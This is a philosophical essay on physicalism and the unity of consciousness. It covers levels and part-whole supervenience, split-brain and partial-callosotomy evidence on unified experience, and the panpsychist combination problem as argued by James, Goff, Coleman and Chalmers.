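Hüttemann and Papineau (2005), in *Physicalism decomposed*, distinguish two doctrines that philosophers often combine under the name "physicalism". Levels physicalism is the view that anything apparently non-physical, such as a mental state, is identical to something physical or supervenes on it with metaphysical necessity. Part-whole physicalism is the view that microscopic parts and their laws determine larger physical things, and not the other way round.

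Hüttemann illustrates the distinction with a magnet. One question is whether the magnetic state of a piece of iron corresponds to a certain microscopic state of the same piece, which physicists call a spin-wave state. Another is whether that spin-wave state follows from the states of the individual atoms and their interactions. The first question is about two descriptions of one thing, and the second is about a thing and its parts. Similarly, whether Ann's pain supervenes on the state of her brain is a separate question from whether the state of her brain supervenes on her neurons and their relations.

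Different arguments support the two doctrines. The argument from causal closure is that physical effects have full physical causes, so mental states that have physical effects must be physical. Hüttemann and Papineau observe that this argument does not establish whether those physical causes are determined by their parts.

Hüttemann and Papineau accept levels physicalism but are inclined to reject part-whole physicalism. Their reason does not count against part-whole supervenience, which does not require the parts to have priority over the whole. In classical mechanics, the mass of a compound is the sum of the masses of its parts, m₁ + m₂ + m₃ = m₄. Any three of these values fix the fourth, so the equation gives the parts no such priority.

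Either kind of supervenience can still hold without the other. Suppose first that our world were entirely classical, and that a physical copy of it without experience were possible. In both worlds the masses, positions and velocities of the particles would fix every physical property of every brain, so part-whole supervenience in Healey's sense would hold. Mind-body supervenience would fail, because Ann would be in pain while her physical copy felt nothing. This is roughly the position of a dualist who accepts classical physics, and Hüttemann and Papineau suggest that Chalmers may hold a view of this kind.

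Suppose brains have a physical property W that can vary while their parts, and the relations among those parts, stay the same. Suppose also that, as a matter of metaphysical necessity, a person is in pain if and only if their brain has W. Two people who match in every physical respect match in W, and therefore in whether they are in pain, so mind-body supervenience holds. But two brains can match in all their parts and relations while only one has W, so part-whole supervenience fails. A physicalist could accept this world, since W is a physical property.

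If both kinds of supervenience hold, then by transitivity experience supervenes on the parts of the brain and the relations among them, at least in worlds with our physical laws. This combined claim is what matters for the panpsychist's argument about unity, and neither kind of supervenience implies it alone.

### Merricks's counterexample

Healey's version of part-whole supervenience is compatible with the zombie case only because it is about physical properties. A wider version could cover all the qualitative intrinsic properties of a whole, including consciousness. Merricks argues that such a version is false, without appealing to quantum physics or zombies.

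Suppose a conscious person loses a finger and, for an instant, the remaining atoms are just as they were before, both in themselves and in their relations to one another. Before the accident, those atoms made up everything in the person except the finger, which Merricks calls the finger-complement. If intrinsic properties supervene on atoms, the finger-complement was already conscious. The person and the finger-complement would then have been two conscious beings, and there would have been many more if one also counts the person minus a tooth or a toe. Merricks concludes that the wider version is false whether or not the finger-complement existed. If it did not exist, the wider version is false because it also implies that atoms arranged alike always make up an object.

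Sider rejects the assumption that being conscious is intrinsic. The part of a house that includes everything but one window is not itself a house while the window is in place, but it would be one if the window had never existed. Sider thinks that, similarly, large parts of a conscious being are not further conscious beings, so whether something is conscious depends partly on what it is attached to. In support, Sider imagines an exact copy of the finger-complement (all of a person except one finger) in a world of its own. The copy has a working brain and is not part of a larger person, so it seems plausible that it is conscious.

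Moran, in *Living without microphysical supervenience*, considers it a drawback to say that consciousness is extrinsic, because whether a creature has an inner life seems to depend only on the creature. He accepts Merricks's argument but holds that consciousness is grounded in a thing's atoms and their relations. On this view, atoms can make a person conscious even though similar atoms within a larger person do not make a second conscious being.

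The counterexample compares a whole person with a large part of a person, and depends on how many conscious beings are present. It does not directly show that two whole people with matching atoms could differ in what they feel. Merricks's conclusion would have that result, however, if the copy in its own world were unconscious, since the copy matches the injured person atom for atom. Sider's judgement about the copy therefore gives a physicalist a good reason to resist the argument.

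### Whether Gambini and Pullin combine the two claims

Gambini and Pullin do sometimes treat the relation between mind and body separately. In *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem*, they object that Chalmers's psychophysical laws leave experience without effects, and this objection does not depend on how wholes relate to their parts.

Their descriptions of the classical programme are less careful. Gambini moves from a general definition of supervenience to a claim about systems and their parts without saying how the two are connected. In their 2024 paper on the combination problem, Gambini and Pullin say that on a physicalist view based on classical physics, the lower level contains all the information and consciousness must emerge from it. They support this with the example of total energy, which is a function of the particles' positions and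 velocities. But classical mechanics has a formula for energy and none for experience, so extending the example to experience requires the additional premise that experience supervenes on the physical state of the whole.

Their argument can be read as describing a physicalist who already accepts that premise. Philip Pettit, for example, defended a "microphysicalism" on which everything consists of microphysical things and obeys microphysical laws. On this reading, the argument omits a premise but is not invalid.

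The missing premise still affects what quantum mechanics could show about physicalism. If entangled particles have a joint state that their separate states and relations do not determine, part-whole supervenience fails and Pettit's position has to change. Levels physicalism does not have to change, because the joint state is itself physical, and a physicalist can say that experience supervenes on it.

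## The unity of consciousness and physicalist accounts of it

When Ann talks to Bo, she sees his face and hears his voice together, as one experience. Philosophers call this the unity of consciousness. If Ann only saw Bo through a window while Cy heard him on the telephone, there would be an experience of the face and an experience of the voice, but nobody would have both. If experience supervenes on the parts of the brain and the relations among them, its unity must too. Physicalists usually look for the base of this unity in the connections that let distant parts of the brain share information.

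### Binding, access and joint experience

*What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (Bayne and Chalmers 2003) distinguishes several senses of "unity". One is objectual unity, as when Ann experiences the shape of Bo's face, the movement of his lips and the sound of his voice as belonging to one person. This unity depends on how things seem to Ann, so it would fail if an echo made the voice seem to come from someone behind her. It also covers only some of her experiences. If her shoulder aches while Bo talks, the ache does not seem to be a feature of Bo.

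Access unity concerns what Ann can do with the contents of her experiences. She can report that Bo looks tired and that he sounds cheerful, each of these separately. She can also report both together, wonder about the mismatch and ask him how he is. Two states are access-unified when the conjunction of their contents is available for report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour.

Two states are phenomenally unified when there is something it is like to have both at once. There is something it is like for Ann to see the face, and something it is like for her to hear the voice. If the two are phenomenally unified, there is also something it is like for her to do both at once, and what each is like is an aspect of that. As a matter of logic, anyone who is in state A and in state B is in the state A-and-B. Bayne and Chalmers make the further claim that there is something it is like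 to be in A-and-B.

Neuroscientists often discuss unity as the binding problem. Different areas of the visual system may represent colour and shape, and the problem is how the brain combines them correctly, so that a person reports a red square and a blue circle instead of a red circle and a blue square. Bayne and Chalmers regard this as an engineering question about how separate pieces of information become available together. They distinguish it from the question of why the person experiences the information as bound, which an answer to the engineering question could leave open.

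Bayne and Chalmers defend the thesis that, necessarily, all of a subject's experiences at a time are phenomenally unified. They find it hard to imagine someone having two experiences at once without a joint experience of both, though they are not certain the thesis is true. *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) objects that they do not specify what a subject is, and that every plausible definition makes the thesis trivial. For example, if a subject is defined as whatever has a single field of experience, no subject could be a counterexample.

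Access unity, by contrast, can fail in healthy people. In 1960 George Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a fraction of a second, then sounded a tone to indicate which row to report. People reported an average of 3.3 of the four letters, whichever row it was, which suggests that about ten of the twelve letters were available. But when Sperling asked for all twelve, they reported only 4.5. They seem to have had access to any one row but not to all three at once. A person may still see the whole array in one experience while being able to report only some of it, so Bayne and Chalmers see no reason to infer that the experience was divided.

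### The global workspace

A physicalist about unity claims that any two brains that matched in the states of their parts, and in how those parts are connected and exchange information, would either both have unified experiences or both lack them. The claim does not require defining unity in physical terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) points out that even someone who thinks unity cannot be analysed in terms of other features of experience can hold that it supervenes on the brain.

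Global workspace theory is one proposal about which connections matter. Bernard Baars introduced it in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed a neural version of it.

1. Specialised processes in Ann's brain analyse Bo's face and voice at the same time. None of this is conscious yet.
2. The results compete for entry to a workspace that can hold very little at once, and attention favours some of them.
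3. The workspace, a network of neurons with long-range connections, mainly towards the front of the brain, keeps the winning information active and broadcasts it.
4. Systems for speech, memory, planning and movement can then all use the information, so Ann can answer Bo, remember what he said or step towards him.

According to the theory, information becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it. This explains access unity well. If information about Bo's face and voice is in the workspace together, the same systems can use both, and Ann can say that he looks tired but sounds cheerful. The theory explains less about objectual unity, because the specialised processes do much of the matching of the voice to the lips.

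Global workspace theory explains phenomenal unity only if being broadcast together is the same thing as being experienced together. Functionalists will accept this identity for the same reasons they identify pain with whatever plays the pain role. Others can agree that the broadcast explains everything a person says and does, and still ask why it is accompanied by a joint experience. The disagreement also affects how to interpret Sperling's experiment, in which people briefly saw rows of letters and then heard a tone that indicated which row to report. If the workspace had room for only one row, a workspace theorist can say that people were conscious in detail only of the row the tone picked out. Bayne and Chalmers think it somewhat more plausible that they experienced all the letters.

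### Cutting the corpus callosum

An ideal test of the physicalist account would keep the parts of a brain and remove a relation among them. Surgeons sometimes come close to this when they treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two hemispheres. The bundle has about 250 million fibres, according to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025). Both hemispheres survive the operation, as do some smaller connections, mostly deep in the brain.

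The right hemisphere receives what a person sees to the left of where they are looking, and it controls the left hand. The left hemisphere receives what is on the right, controls the right hand and, in most people, produces speech. Experimenters can therefore give information to one hemisphere and ask for a response from the other. The Scientist's *Split Brain Syndrome* describes a 1967 study in which Michael Gazzaniga and Roger Sperry found that three patients easily named objects in the right hand or right visual field but could not name those on the left.

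The patients had perceived the objects on the left in some way, since their left hands could pick them out from an array. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe, who saw the word "Texas" in his left visual field and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but could not explain why. When another patient, J.W., saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog.

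Access unity clearly breaks down in these experiments. Each word is available for some kinds of response, but their combination is available for none. Outside the laboratory, however, split-brain patients behave much like other people and say that they feel unchanged. In *Unifying control over the body*, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) nevertheless conclude that each hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness. They cite a 1994 experiment in which patients searched for a visual target about twice as fast when the display spanned both visual fields as when it was all in one field. People with an intact corpus callosum showed no such advantage. This is good evidence that the hemispheres search independently, but weaker evidence for two streams of consciousness, because, as de Haan and colleagues point out, many unconscious processes run independently in a healthy brain.

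In 2003 Bayne and Chalmers suggested instead that the patients might still have a single field of experience but poor access to it. A patient who sees "cat" on the left and "dog" on the right would experience both words but be unable to report them together, and would be mistaken about their own experience. Bayne later abandoned this interpretation, partly because access disunity is the best behavioural evidence anyone could have for phenomenal disunity, and if it does not count, behaviour can hardly settle the question.

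### Divided perception with a single agent

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic results in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut, as scans confirmed. The patients could not compare stimuli across the two visual fields, as earlier studies had found. But they knew when a stimulus was present anywhere in the visual field, and they recognised its location, orientation and identity well above chance. Their performance was the same whether they answered in speech, with the left hand or with the right hand, even on trials where they reported being confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that cutting the corpus callosum divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

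On this view a patient is a single agent who receives two streams of visual information and cannot combine them. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync. If Ann saw Bo's lips move out of sync with his voice, she would still be one person who both saw and heard him. *Visual integration across fixation* later reported a similar division in the patient D.D.C., whose automatic processing of shapes seemed split between the hemispheres, while his deliberate judgements seemed unified.

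Volz and colleagues replied that two separate streams could produce the same behaviour. One hemisphere might cue the other through small eye or face movements that an observer might not notice. Either hemisphere can control either arm in simple pointing tasks, and connections deep in the brain may also carry rough information about location. They noted that in Pinto's first experiment the patient could point with either hand to a stimulus in either field, but could not identify a stimulus using the hand on the opposite side, as they would expect from cueing.

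The spoken answers need a different explanation, since the right hemisphere normally cannot speak. In an earlier study, two patients could say which of two possible numbers appeared on the left, but took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer than for numbers on the right. One of them could name any number from 2 to 9, and took steadily longer for larger numbers. He said he counted silently until a number "stood out". Pinto and colleagues had not published reaction times for their experiments with spoken answers, so nobody could check whether their patients were doing something similar.

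In 2020, de Haan, Pinto, Volz and other researchers from both sides of the debate agreed that the evidence did not show whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two. They proposed asking each hemisphere to choose one of four things to imagine and reading both choices from brain scans. Two agents choosing independently and at random would agree about a quarter of the time. Independent choices would be strong evidence for two agents. Consistent agreement would not prove that there was only one, since two agents with the same history might have the same preferences.

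Even if Pinto and colleagues are right, their result does not refute the physicalist account. Oxford University Press (2017) published a summary that took the result to show that conscious unity does not need connections between the cortical hemispheres. But the patients still had the deeper connections, and one body that both hemispheres could sense and move. Their unity would count against the claim that conscious unity depends specifically on the corpus callosum, and perhaps against global workspace theory. De Haan and colleagues think that theory implies two consciousnesses in such patients, because each hemisphere has its own frontal areas that could broadcast information.

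### Patients who keep some of the fibres

If unity depends on connection, it matters what happens when surgeons cut most of the corpus callosum but not all of it. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compares three patients after complete operations with a man, B.T., who kept about a centimetre of fibres at the back. His surgeon had meant to cut the whole bundle but stopped because an artery was becoming congested.

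Each test came in two versions. In one, the same hemisphere received the stimulus and produced the response, and in the other the information had to cross between hemispheres. For example, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same spot, or the matching spot on the other hand. The table shows the number of correct answers. A patient who was guessing would get about one in five right on the finger and object tests, and one in four or five on the touch tests.

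| Test | B.T. (partial) | N.R. (complete) | T.J. (complete) | L.J. (complete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the right (same hemisphere) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Say how many fingers appear on the left (crossing) | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Locate a touch on the same hand (same hemisphere) | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locate a touch on the other hand (crossing) | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
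| Name an object in the right hand (same hemisphere) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Name an object in the left hand (crossing) | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

T.J. did only one trial with an object in her left hand because she said she felt nothing there, although she could locate every touch on that hand with the hand itself. B.T. showed no disconnection on any test. This surprised the researchers, who had expected him to transfer only visual information because neuroscientists associate his remaining fibres with vision.

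The sample is small, and some patients do not fit the pattern neatly. N.R. named three of five objects in his left hand, which the researchers counted as a failure because it narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers first tested B.T. almost six years after his operation, but the others between six months and three years after theirs. Some earlier patients with similar remaining fibres showed selective deficits in the first months, so B.T.'s brain may have reorganised around the fibres he kept. People born without a corpus callosum often show no disconnection either, presumably because their brains develop other routes.

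Brain scans support the comparison. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, found that activity in the two hemispheres remained coordinated after partial operations, but that complete operations widely disrupted this coordination. However, coordinated activity is not the same as shared information. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, researchers reported that some networks for sensation and movement still looked coordinated after complete operations, even though the patients' behaviour showed disconnection. They then studied whether receiving the same input could make disconnected hemispheres look connected.

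The disagreement with Pinto's group continued at a symposium in March 2026. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), de Haan restated the 2017 conclusions. Michael Miller reported that some of the new patients had done a version of Pinto's task with eye tracking and had shown no sign of unified control. Both groups may be right about their own patients, since Pinto's had lived with a divided brain for many years, which gave them more time to develop other ways of coordinating the hemispheres.

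These studies support the claim that access unity depends on neural connections. The patients with no fibres left in the corpus callosum lost much of this unity, while B.T., who kept a centimetre of the callosum, did not. Supervenience requires any difference in unity to come with a physical difference, which here is whether any callosal fibres remain. It does not require unity to decline in proportion to the number of fibres cut. B.T.'s brain differs greatly from an intact one, yet he performed like someone with an intact brain. Supervenience allows this, just as it allows an octopus and a human both to be in pain.

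The evidence of covariation does not show why connections should produce a joint experience. A dualist who believes in psychophysical laws would expect the same results if one of those laws tied unity to the exchange of information. None of the tests measures phenomenal unity directly. They measure what patients can report, compare or do, so two researchers who agree on every score in the table can still disagree about whether T.J. has one stream of consciousness or two.

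### Partial unity

Some philosophers think the choice between one stream of consciousness and two is too simple. Suppose Ann has a split brain, and her right hemisphere sees Bo's face, her left hemisphere sees his raised hand, and both hear his voice. On the partial-unity view, which Michael Lockwood has discussed, she could have a single experience of the voice that is unified with her experience of the face and with her experience of the hand, although the experiences of the face and the hand are not unified with each other. Unity would then be like being next door, since one house can be next door to a second, and the second next door to a third, without the first being next door to the third.

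This view fits patients who integrate some information between the hemispheres but not all of it. It also suits physicalism, since two overlapping brain networks can share a part. But it conflicts with Bayne and Chalmers's thesis, because no experience would include the face, the hand and the voice together. They suspect that such a case is impossible, or even incoherent. Susan Hurley had already argued in 1998 that our inability to imagine partial unity does not make it unintelligible, because there could be nothing it is like to be partially unified.

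Elizabeth Schechter adds that if we had to be able to imagine a patient's consciousness from a single point of view, we would have to reject two streams as well. She still prefers two streams, because if the hemispheres belong to two subjects, a shared experience of the voice would belong to both, whereas experiences are usually distinguished partly by whose they are. Defenders of two streams can instead say that there are two exactly similar experiences of the voice, one in each hemisphere. Bayne objects that a single subject cannot have two experiences with the same content at the same time. The argument therefore depends on how many subjects there are, a question the patients were supposed to help decide. In 1971 Nagel suggested that the patients might have no whole number of minds.

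Bayne now favours a "switch" model, on which a split-brain patient has one unified stream of consciousness that moves between the hemispheres as attention does. The patient's ordinary behaviour might then depend mostly on one hemisphere, or on rapid switching. Bayne thinks the model's most serious problem is explaining why patients rarely notice any conflict between what the two hemispheres represent.

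Unity might also depend on more than the brain. Hurley proposed that when a person moves, the resulting sensations can link the two hemispheres through the body and the world. Peter Godfrey-Smith has developed this idea, partly because only placental mammals have large direct connections between the hemispheres. Birds have fewer, and reptiles and fish fewer still, yet most animals act as single agents. If Hurley is right, the supervenience base for unity must include a creature's body and some of its surroundings, much as the base for seeing a tree must include the tree.

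### Whether unity is less than it seems

Bayne and Chalmers begin from the impression that a person's experiences at a given time are all aspects of one encompassing experience. Daniel Dennett has argued that much of this apparent unity is an illusion. Christopher Hill reports that, however hard he tries, he cannot find an experience that contains all the others he is having. Introspection could also lead people to overestimate unity, either because they fail to notice disunity or because attending to separate experiences brings them together.

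Hill concludes that "unity" refers to several relations, such as binding, joint access and shared attention, which resemble one another but have no common nature. If he is right, physicalists have less to explain. Once they had explained how Ann's brain matches Bo's voice to his lips, and makes both available to the systems that control what she says and does, there would be no further fact to explain about the experiences being together. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes, however, that Hill's arguments target particular theories of unity, and it is not clear that they rule out every general account.

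Ann may doubt that everything she is now experiencing, from the ache in her shoulder to the light in the room, belongs to one total experience. It is much harder for her to doubt that she is hearing Bo while she sees him, and that this is different from her seeing him while Cy hears him. If there is something it is like for her to see and hear him at once, physicalists must explain why connected processes in one brain make up that experience when unconnected processes in two brains do not. William James thought that no combination of separate experiences could make up a single one, and panpsychists have to answer him as well.

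## Why panpsychists say that parts in relation do not make one subject

Most panpsychists agree with Chalmers that no description of the brain's parts and their physical relations guarantees experience. They respond by supposing that electrons or other fundamental things have very simple experiences of their own. But when Ann sees Bo and hears him, the experience belongs to her and not to any of her electrons. Panpsychists therefore have to explain how small experiences could combine into one of hers, and philosophers who favour panpsychism have made some of the strongest arguments that panpsychists cannot explain this.

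### What physicists leave out

Physicists describe an electron by what it does. Its charge, for example, makes it repel other electrons and attract protons. Goff argues in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem* that this description leaves out what an electron is apart from what it does. Bertrand Russell and Arthur Eddington made the same point in the 1920s. Galen Strawson, who credits them with it in the *London Review of Books*, writes that truths such as F = ma are about quantities and relations, and leave open the intrinsic nature of the things related.

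The argument for panpsychism then runs as follows.

1. Physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter.
2. Matter must also have an intrinsic nature, since something has to have the structure and do the behaving.
3. The only intrinsic nature anyone knows about is experience, which at least some matter has, namely the matter in brains.
4. The simplest hypothesis is that the rest of matter has an intrinsic nature of the same general kind.

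Goff compares physics to a black-and-white outline of the world. We know the colour of one region, the brains of organisms, and the simplest way to fill in the rest is to use the same colour. Goff thinks this supports panpsychism much as measurements of the speed of light support special relativity, because each theory is the most elegant one that fits the data. This comparison overstates the support for panpsychism. Physicists have also confirmed many further predictions of relativity, whereas Goff concedes that no observational data support panpsychism and relies only on the fact that consciousness exists. Brains are also a tiny and unusual sample from which to generalise about all matter.

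In *Realistic Monism* (2006), Strawson calls a view of this kind "real physicalism" because it holds that experience belongs to physical things. He distinguishes it from "physicsalism", the faith that the terms of physics could capture the whole nature of concrete reality. In *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness* (2009), Goff considers it merely a matter of terminology whether the view is called physicalism. The view is not physicalism under Howell's condition that nothing in the physical base may involve experience.

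Part of panpsychism's appeal is that it seems to answer Kim's exclusion argument. Chalmers explains in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* that if an experience plays the role of mass, it has effects whenever mass does, and causal closure still holds. If such small experiences also make up Ann's pain, her pain has effects too.

The main objection is that physics may leave nothing out. If a property consists entirely in its role in the laws, as some philosophers think, matter has no further nature that experience could be. Critics of this view reply that if every property is only a power to affect other things, and those effects only give things further powers, nothing definite ever happens. Defenders of the view answer that the whole pattern of powers may make each one definite. The dispute is unresolved.

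Goff acknowledges that the argument assumes the combination of physicalism about consciousness and this view of physical properties is false. This is a large assumption because it affects the third step as well as the second. If pain consisted in its causal role, knowing pain would be knowing more structure, and experience would not be an example of an intrinsic nature. Panpsychists usually rule this out by appeal to zombies, so the intrinsic-nature argument gives no reason to reject physicalism that is independent of the zombie argument. It suggests where to put experience once someone has decided that structure is not enough.

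In *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* (2021), on the blog Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll poses a dilemma for non-physicalists. If experience changes how particles move, the known laws of physics are wrong. If it does not, it seems to explain nothing that people do, including their saying that they are conscious. A panpsychist can reply that experience does not interfere with the laws because it is what obeys them. But if some other intrinsic nature played the same roles, every particle would move exactly as it does now, and people would still write books about consciousness. So even if experience has effects, nobody's behaviour is evidence that experience produces them.

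### A hundred feelings

William James attacked the idea that small feelings make up larger ones in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that Chalmers and Goff both quote. However closely a hundred feelings are packed together, James wrote, "each remains the same feeling it always was, shut in its own skin". If a feeling belonging to the whole group did appear, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, a totally new fact that nobody could deduce from the other hundred. James also imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. Even if the men crowd together and each thinks of his word as hard as he can, nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence. William Seager named this difficulty "the combination problem" in 1995.

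James's general reason for thinking this was that nothing combines. When hydrogen and oxygen form water, he held, there are only the old atoms in new positions and their effects on our senses and on other things. Coleman, in *Mental Chemistry* (2012), objects that this is bad chemistry. In a water molecule the oxygen atom shares electrons with the two hydrogen atoms, which alters all three, and the molecule has properties that none of them had, such as a positive and a negative end. Chalmers adds that most philosophers accept that molecules exist whether or not anyone perceives them. If James's argument depended on the claim that nothing combines, panpsychists could dismiss it.

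The example of the twelve men still seems to show that minds resist combination in a way that atoms do not. Coleman explains this through introspection. Suppose Bo could implant one of his memories in Ann by telepathy. Ann might be surprised by it, while Bo would recognise it as his own, so what it is like for her would still differ from what it is like for him. Sharing an experience would not make them one subject. Each subject has a set of experiences that it can attend to, and no other subject has access to that whole set.

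Coleman also retells a story by Ned Block in which tiny aliens build and fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons, copying the behaviour of those particles exactly and so making large amounts of matter. Human colonists who settle nearby eat crops grown from this matter and breathe it in, and after some years their bodies consist of alien spaceships. Every atom in them now contains conscious beings. Yet this seems to have nothing to do with why the colonists are conscious, and the aliens' minds do not combine to form a colonist's mind. Block meant the story as an objection to functionalism, and Daniel Stoljar used it against panpsychism. A panpsychist can reply that the aliens are only inside the particles, whereas an electron's experience is supposed to be its very nature. Coleman answers that the story works just as well if the aliens themselves, without their ships, take the place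 of the particles.

### Subjects, qualities and structure

Chalmers divides the combination problem into three problems. One of them, the subject combination problem, is to explain how small subjects could combine to make a larger one. James's hundred feelings are an example if each feeling has its own subject, since the existence of a hundred subjects does not seem to guarantee the existence of a hundred-and-first.

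The quality combination problem is to explain how the qualities of small experiences could make up the qualities of ours. Physicists recognise only a few fundamental properties, such as mass and charge. If each is one kind of experience, every colour, smell, taste and pain must be made from a few basic qualities. Some mixing seems intelligible, since a subject who experiences some red and some white at the same place plausibly experiences pink. But if one subject experiences red and another experiences white, it doesn't follow that anyone experiences pink. It is also hard to see which few qualities could be mixed to give both the taste of coffee and the sound of a trumpet. Chalmers regards this difficulty as inconclusive, because there may be basic qualities that nobody has thought of and that are general enough for the purpose.

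The structure combination problem arises because experience and the brain seem to have different structures. When Ann looks at Bo, she sees his face as a continuous surface in the middle of her visual field. The corresponding activity in her brain involves separate cells in several areas, and nothing there has the shape and colours of a face. If small experiences match the physical properties of particles, then combining them should yield something with the physical structure of Ann's brain. Chalmers thinks this is one of the more powerful arguments against panpsychism. He thinks the best reply is that the visual field matches the structure of the information in the brain, though not the arrangement of the cells. This is plausible as a description, but Chalmers finds it unclear why small experiences should combine according to patterns of information, which have no special place in basic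 physics.

Introspection raises a related puzzle. Goff argued in 2006 that if billions of tiny experiences made up Ann's experience, and if introspection revealed to her what her experience essentially is, she ought to notice them. Yet a patch of red looks smooth to her. Chalmers replies that introspection might reveal the nature of a phenomenal property without revealing what makes up a particular instance of it. This reply also works for physicalists, who have to explain how billions of neurons could sustain an experience that seems to have no grain.

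Solving one of these problems might leave the others unsolved. A rule for mixing qualities, for example, would not explain who experiences the mixture. Panprotopsychists, who hold that the fundamental properties are not themselves experiences, have no small subjects to combine, but they still have to explain how things without experience could make up a subject. The review *Panpsychism Analysis* describes the subject problem as especially dangerous for panpsychists because it threatens to show that small subjects could not make up a large one, and not only that nobody knows how they do.

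### Panpsychist zombies

Goff turned James's remarks into an argument modelled on the zombie argument against physicalism. Like an ordinary zombie, Goff's "microexperiential zombie" is a physical duplicate of a person, but its fundamental particles have experiences. It lacks only the experience we would attribute to the whole organism. In one of Goff's examples, every particle feels itchy. If someone sticks a knife into this creature, it screams and runs away, but there is no pain of the kind a person would feel.

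A panpsychist will object that itchy particles are the wrong ingredients, so Goff looks for the most helpful ones possible. He takes his own experience at a moment when he feels cold and tired and smells roast beef, and distributes all its aspects among the particles of his duplicate, so that one particle feels cold, another feels tired and a third smells roast beef. It still seems conceivable that nothing feels cold and tired and smells roast beef all at once. Similarly, if one of Ann's particles experienced Bo's face and another experienced his voice, they would be like Ann seeing him while Cy hears him, and it would not follow that anyone both saw and heard him.

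Goff explains these cases by a principle called No Summing of Subjects, which says that the existence of some subjects with certain experiences never entails, by reasoning alone, the existence of another subject. He originally argued that seven Lego bricks stacked on top of one another must form a tower, whereas seven subjects who each see one colour of the spectrum can exist without an eighth who sees white. He later withdrew part of this contrast, because a philosopher can deny without contradiction that bricks ever compose anything. He now thinks the difference lies in how well we understand bricks and experiences.

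Stated in terms of parts and wholes, the resulting argument has three claims.

1. A whole has only what its parts and the relations among them fix.
2. All the small subjects in Ann's body could have the feelings they have, and stand in the physical relations in which they stand, without there being any further subject.
3. There is a further subject, Ann, who has a unified experience.

The second and third claims imply that small experiences in physical relations are not enough for Ann's experience. All three together imply that her parts must have something more than small experiences and physical relations, so anyone who denies this must give up at least one of the claims.

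This argument is directed at one kind of panpsychism. It does not directly target physicalism, since physicalists deny that Ann's electrons feel anything. Removing the feelings from the second claim would make it an argument against physicalism, but that is the original zombie argument. Panpsychists who reject physicalism because physical parts in physical relations do not guarantee a subject therefore face the same objection after they add feelings to the parts.

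### Which panpsychists the argument affects

The word "fix" in the first claim can have a stronger or weaker meaning. Healey's version of part-whole supervenience holds the laws of nature constant. If it is extended from physical properties to experience, Ann's experience might follow from her particles by a law of nature. This is consistent with the second claim, which says only that her particles exist without her in some possible world, perhaps one with other laws. If "fix" instead means that the parts and their relations are enough whatever the laws are, the three claims conflict with the idea that particles have only feelings and physical relations.

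Constitutive panpsychists are committed to this stronger reading because they hold that Ann's experience consists in her particles' experiences and relations. If it does, the particles could not be related in that way without her having that experience. Emergent panpsychists hold instead that Ann's experience is a further thing that arises from small experiences by a basic law, so they can deny the first claim in its strong form. James himself allowed that the hundred feelings "might, by a curious physical law" be the signal for a new one.

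Goff's *There is No Combination Problem* (2011) gives the example of a party. Once people at Bill's house are drinking, dancing and talking, nothing more has to happen for there to be a party. James could not see how a hundred feelings could be enough, in the same way, for there to be a hundred-and-first. Goff concludes that this is a difficulty only for those who think subjects are like parties, and that panpsychists should not think so. A panpsychist takes the experiences of particles to be basic features of reality. If Ann and Bo both see red, they resemble each other in a feature of that same general kind, so Goff argues that their experiences must be basic too. A constitutive panpsychist can answer that two large spheres resemble each other as much as two small ones do, although a large sphere's shape consists in the arrangement of its parts.

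Chalmers points out that emergent panpsychism avoids the combination problem in the same way as dualism and has a similar drawback. If Ann's pain is a basic addition to her particles, and the particles' behavior already has sufficient physical causes, her pain again has no effects. The abstract of Goff's *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* describes the same choice, between a panpsychism with problems like those of physicalism and one with problems like those of dualism. The combination problem is therefore most serious for constitutive panpsychism, the form that was supposed to give experience effects.

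### Whether particles are subjects

Coleman accepts that subjects cannot combine into a further subject, but he denies that particles are subjects. He holds that they have phenomenal qualities, such as redness or painfulness, that nobody experiences.

Many panpsychists assume that qualities cannot exist unless someone is aware of them, because they think a feeling must be felt by someone. If particles in a cloud of interstellar gas have qualities, and no person or animal is there, each particle must then be the subject of its own qualities. Coleman replies with an argument adapted from John Foster. Awareness of redness is a relation to redness, so there must be some redness to be aware of. If the redness existed only through the awareness, there would be nothing to become aware of. Panpsychists cannot say that redness is only a way of being aware, as slowness is a way of driving, because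 they hold that the world is made of qualities. Coleman concludes that qualities must be able to exist without awareness of them. He compares this to the ordinary belief that a red London bus is still red when it is locked in its garage overnight.

On this view, particles without subjects could combine more easily, as patches of paint do. The dots in a painting by Seurat remain separate, but the colours in one by Goya blend where they meet, and each contributes to a single surface. If the particles in a brain had the qualities of coldness, tiredness and the smell of roast beef, and these blended as Goya's colours do, they would form one field containing all three. Coleman thinks that Goff's experience is this blended field, and that nobody could therefore conceive of the field without the experience.

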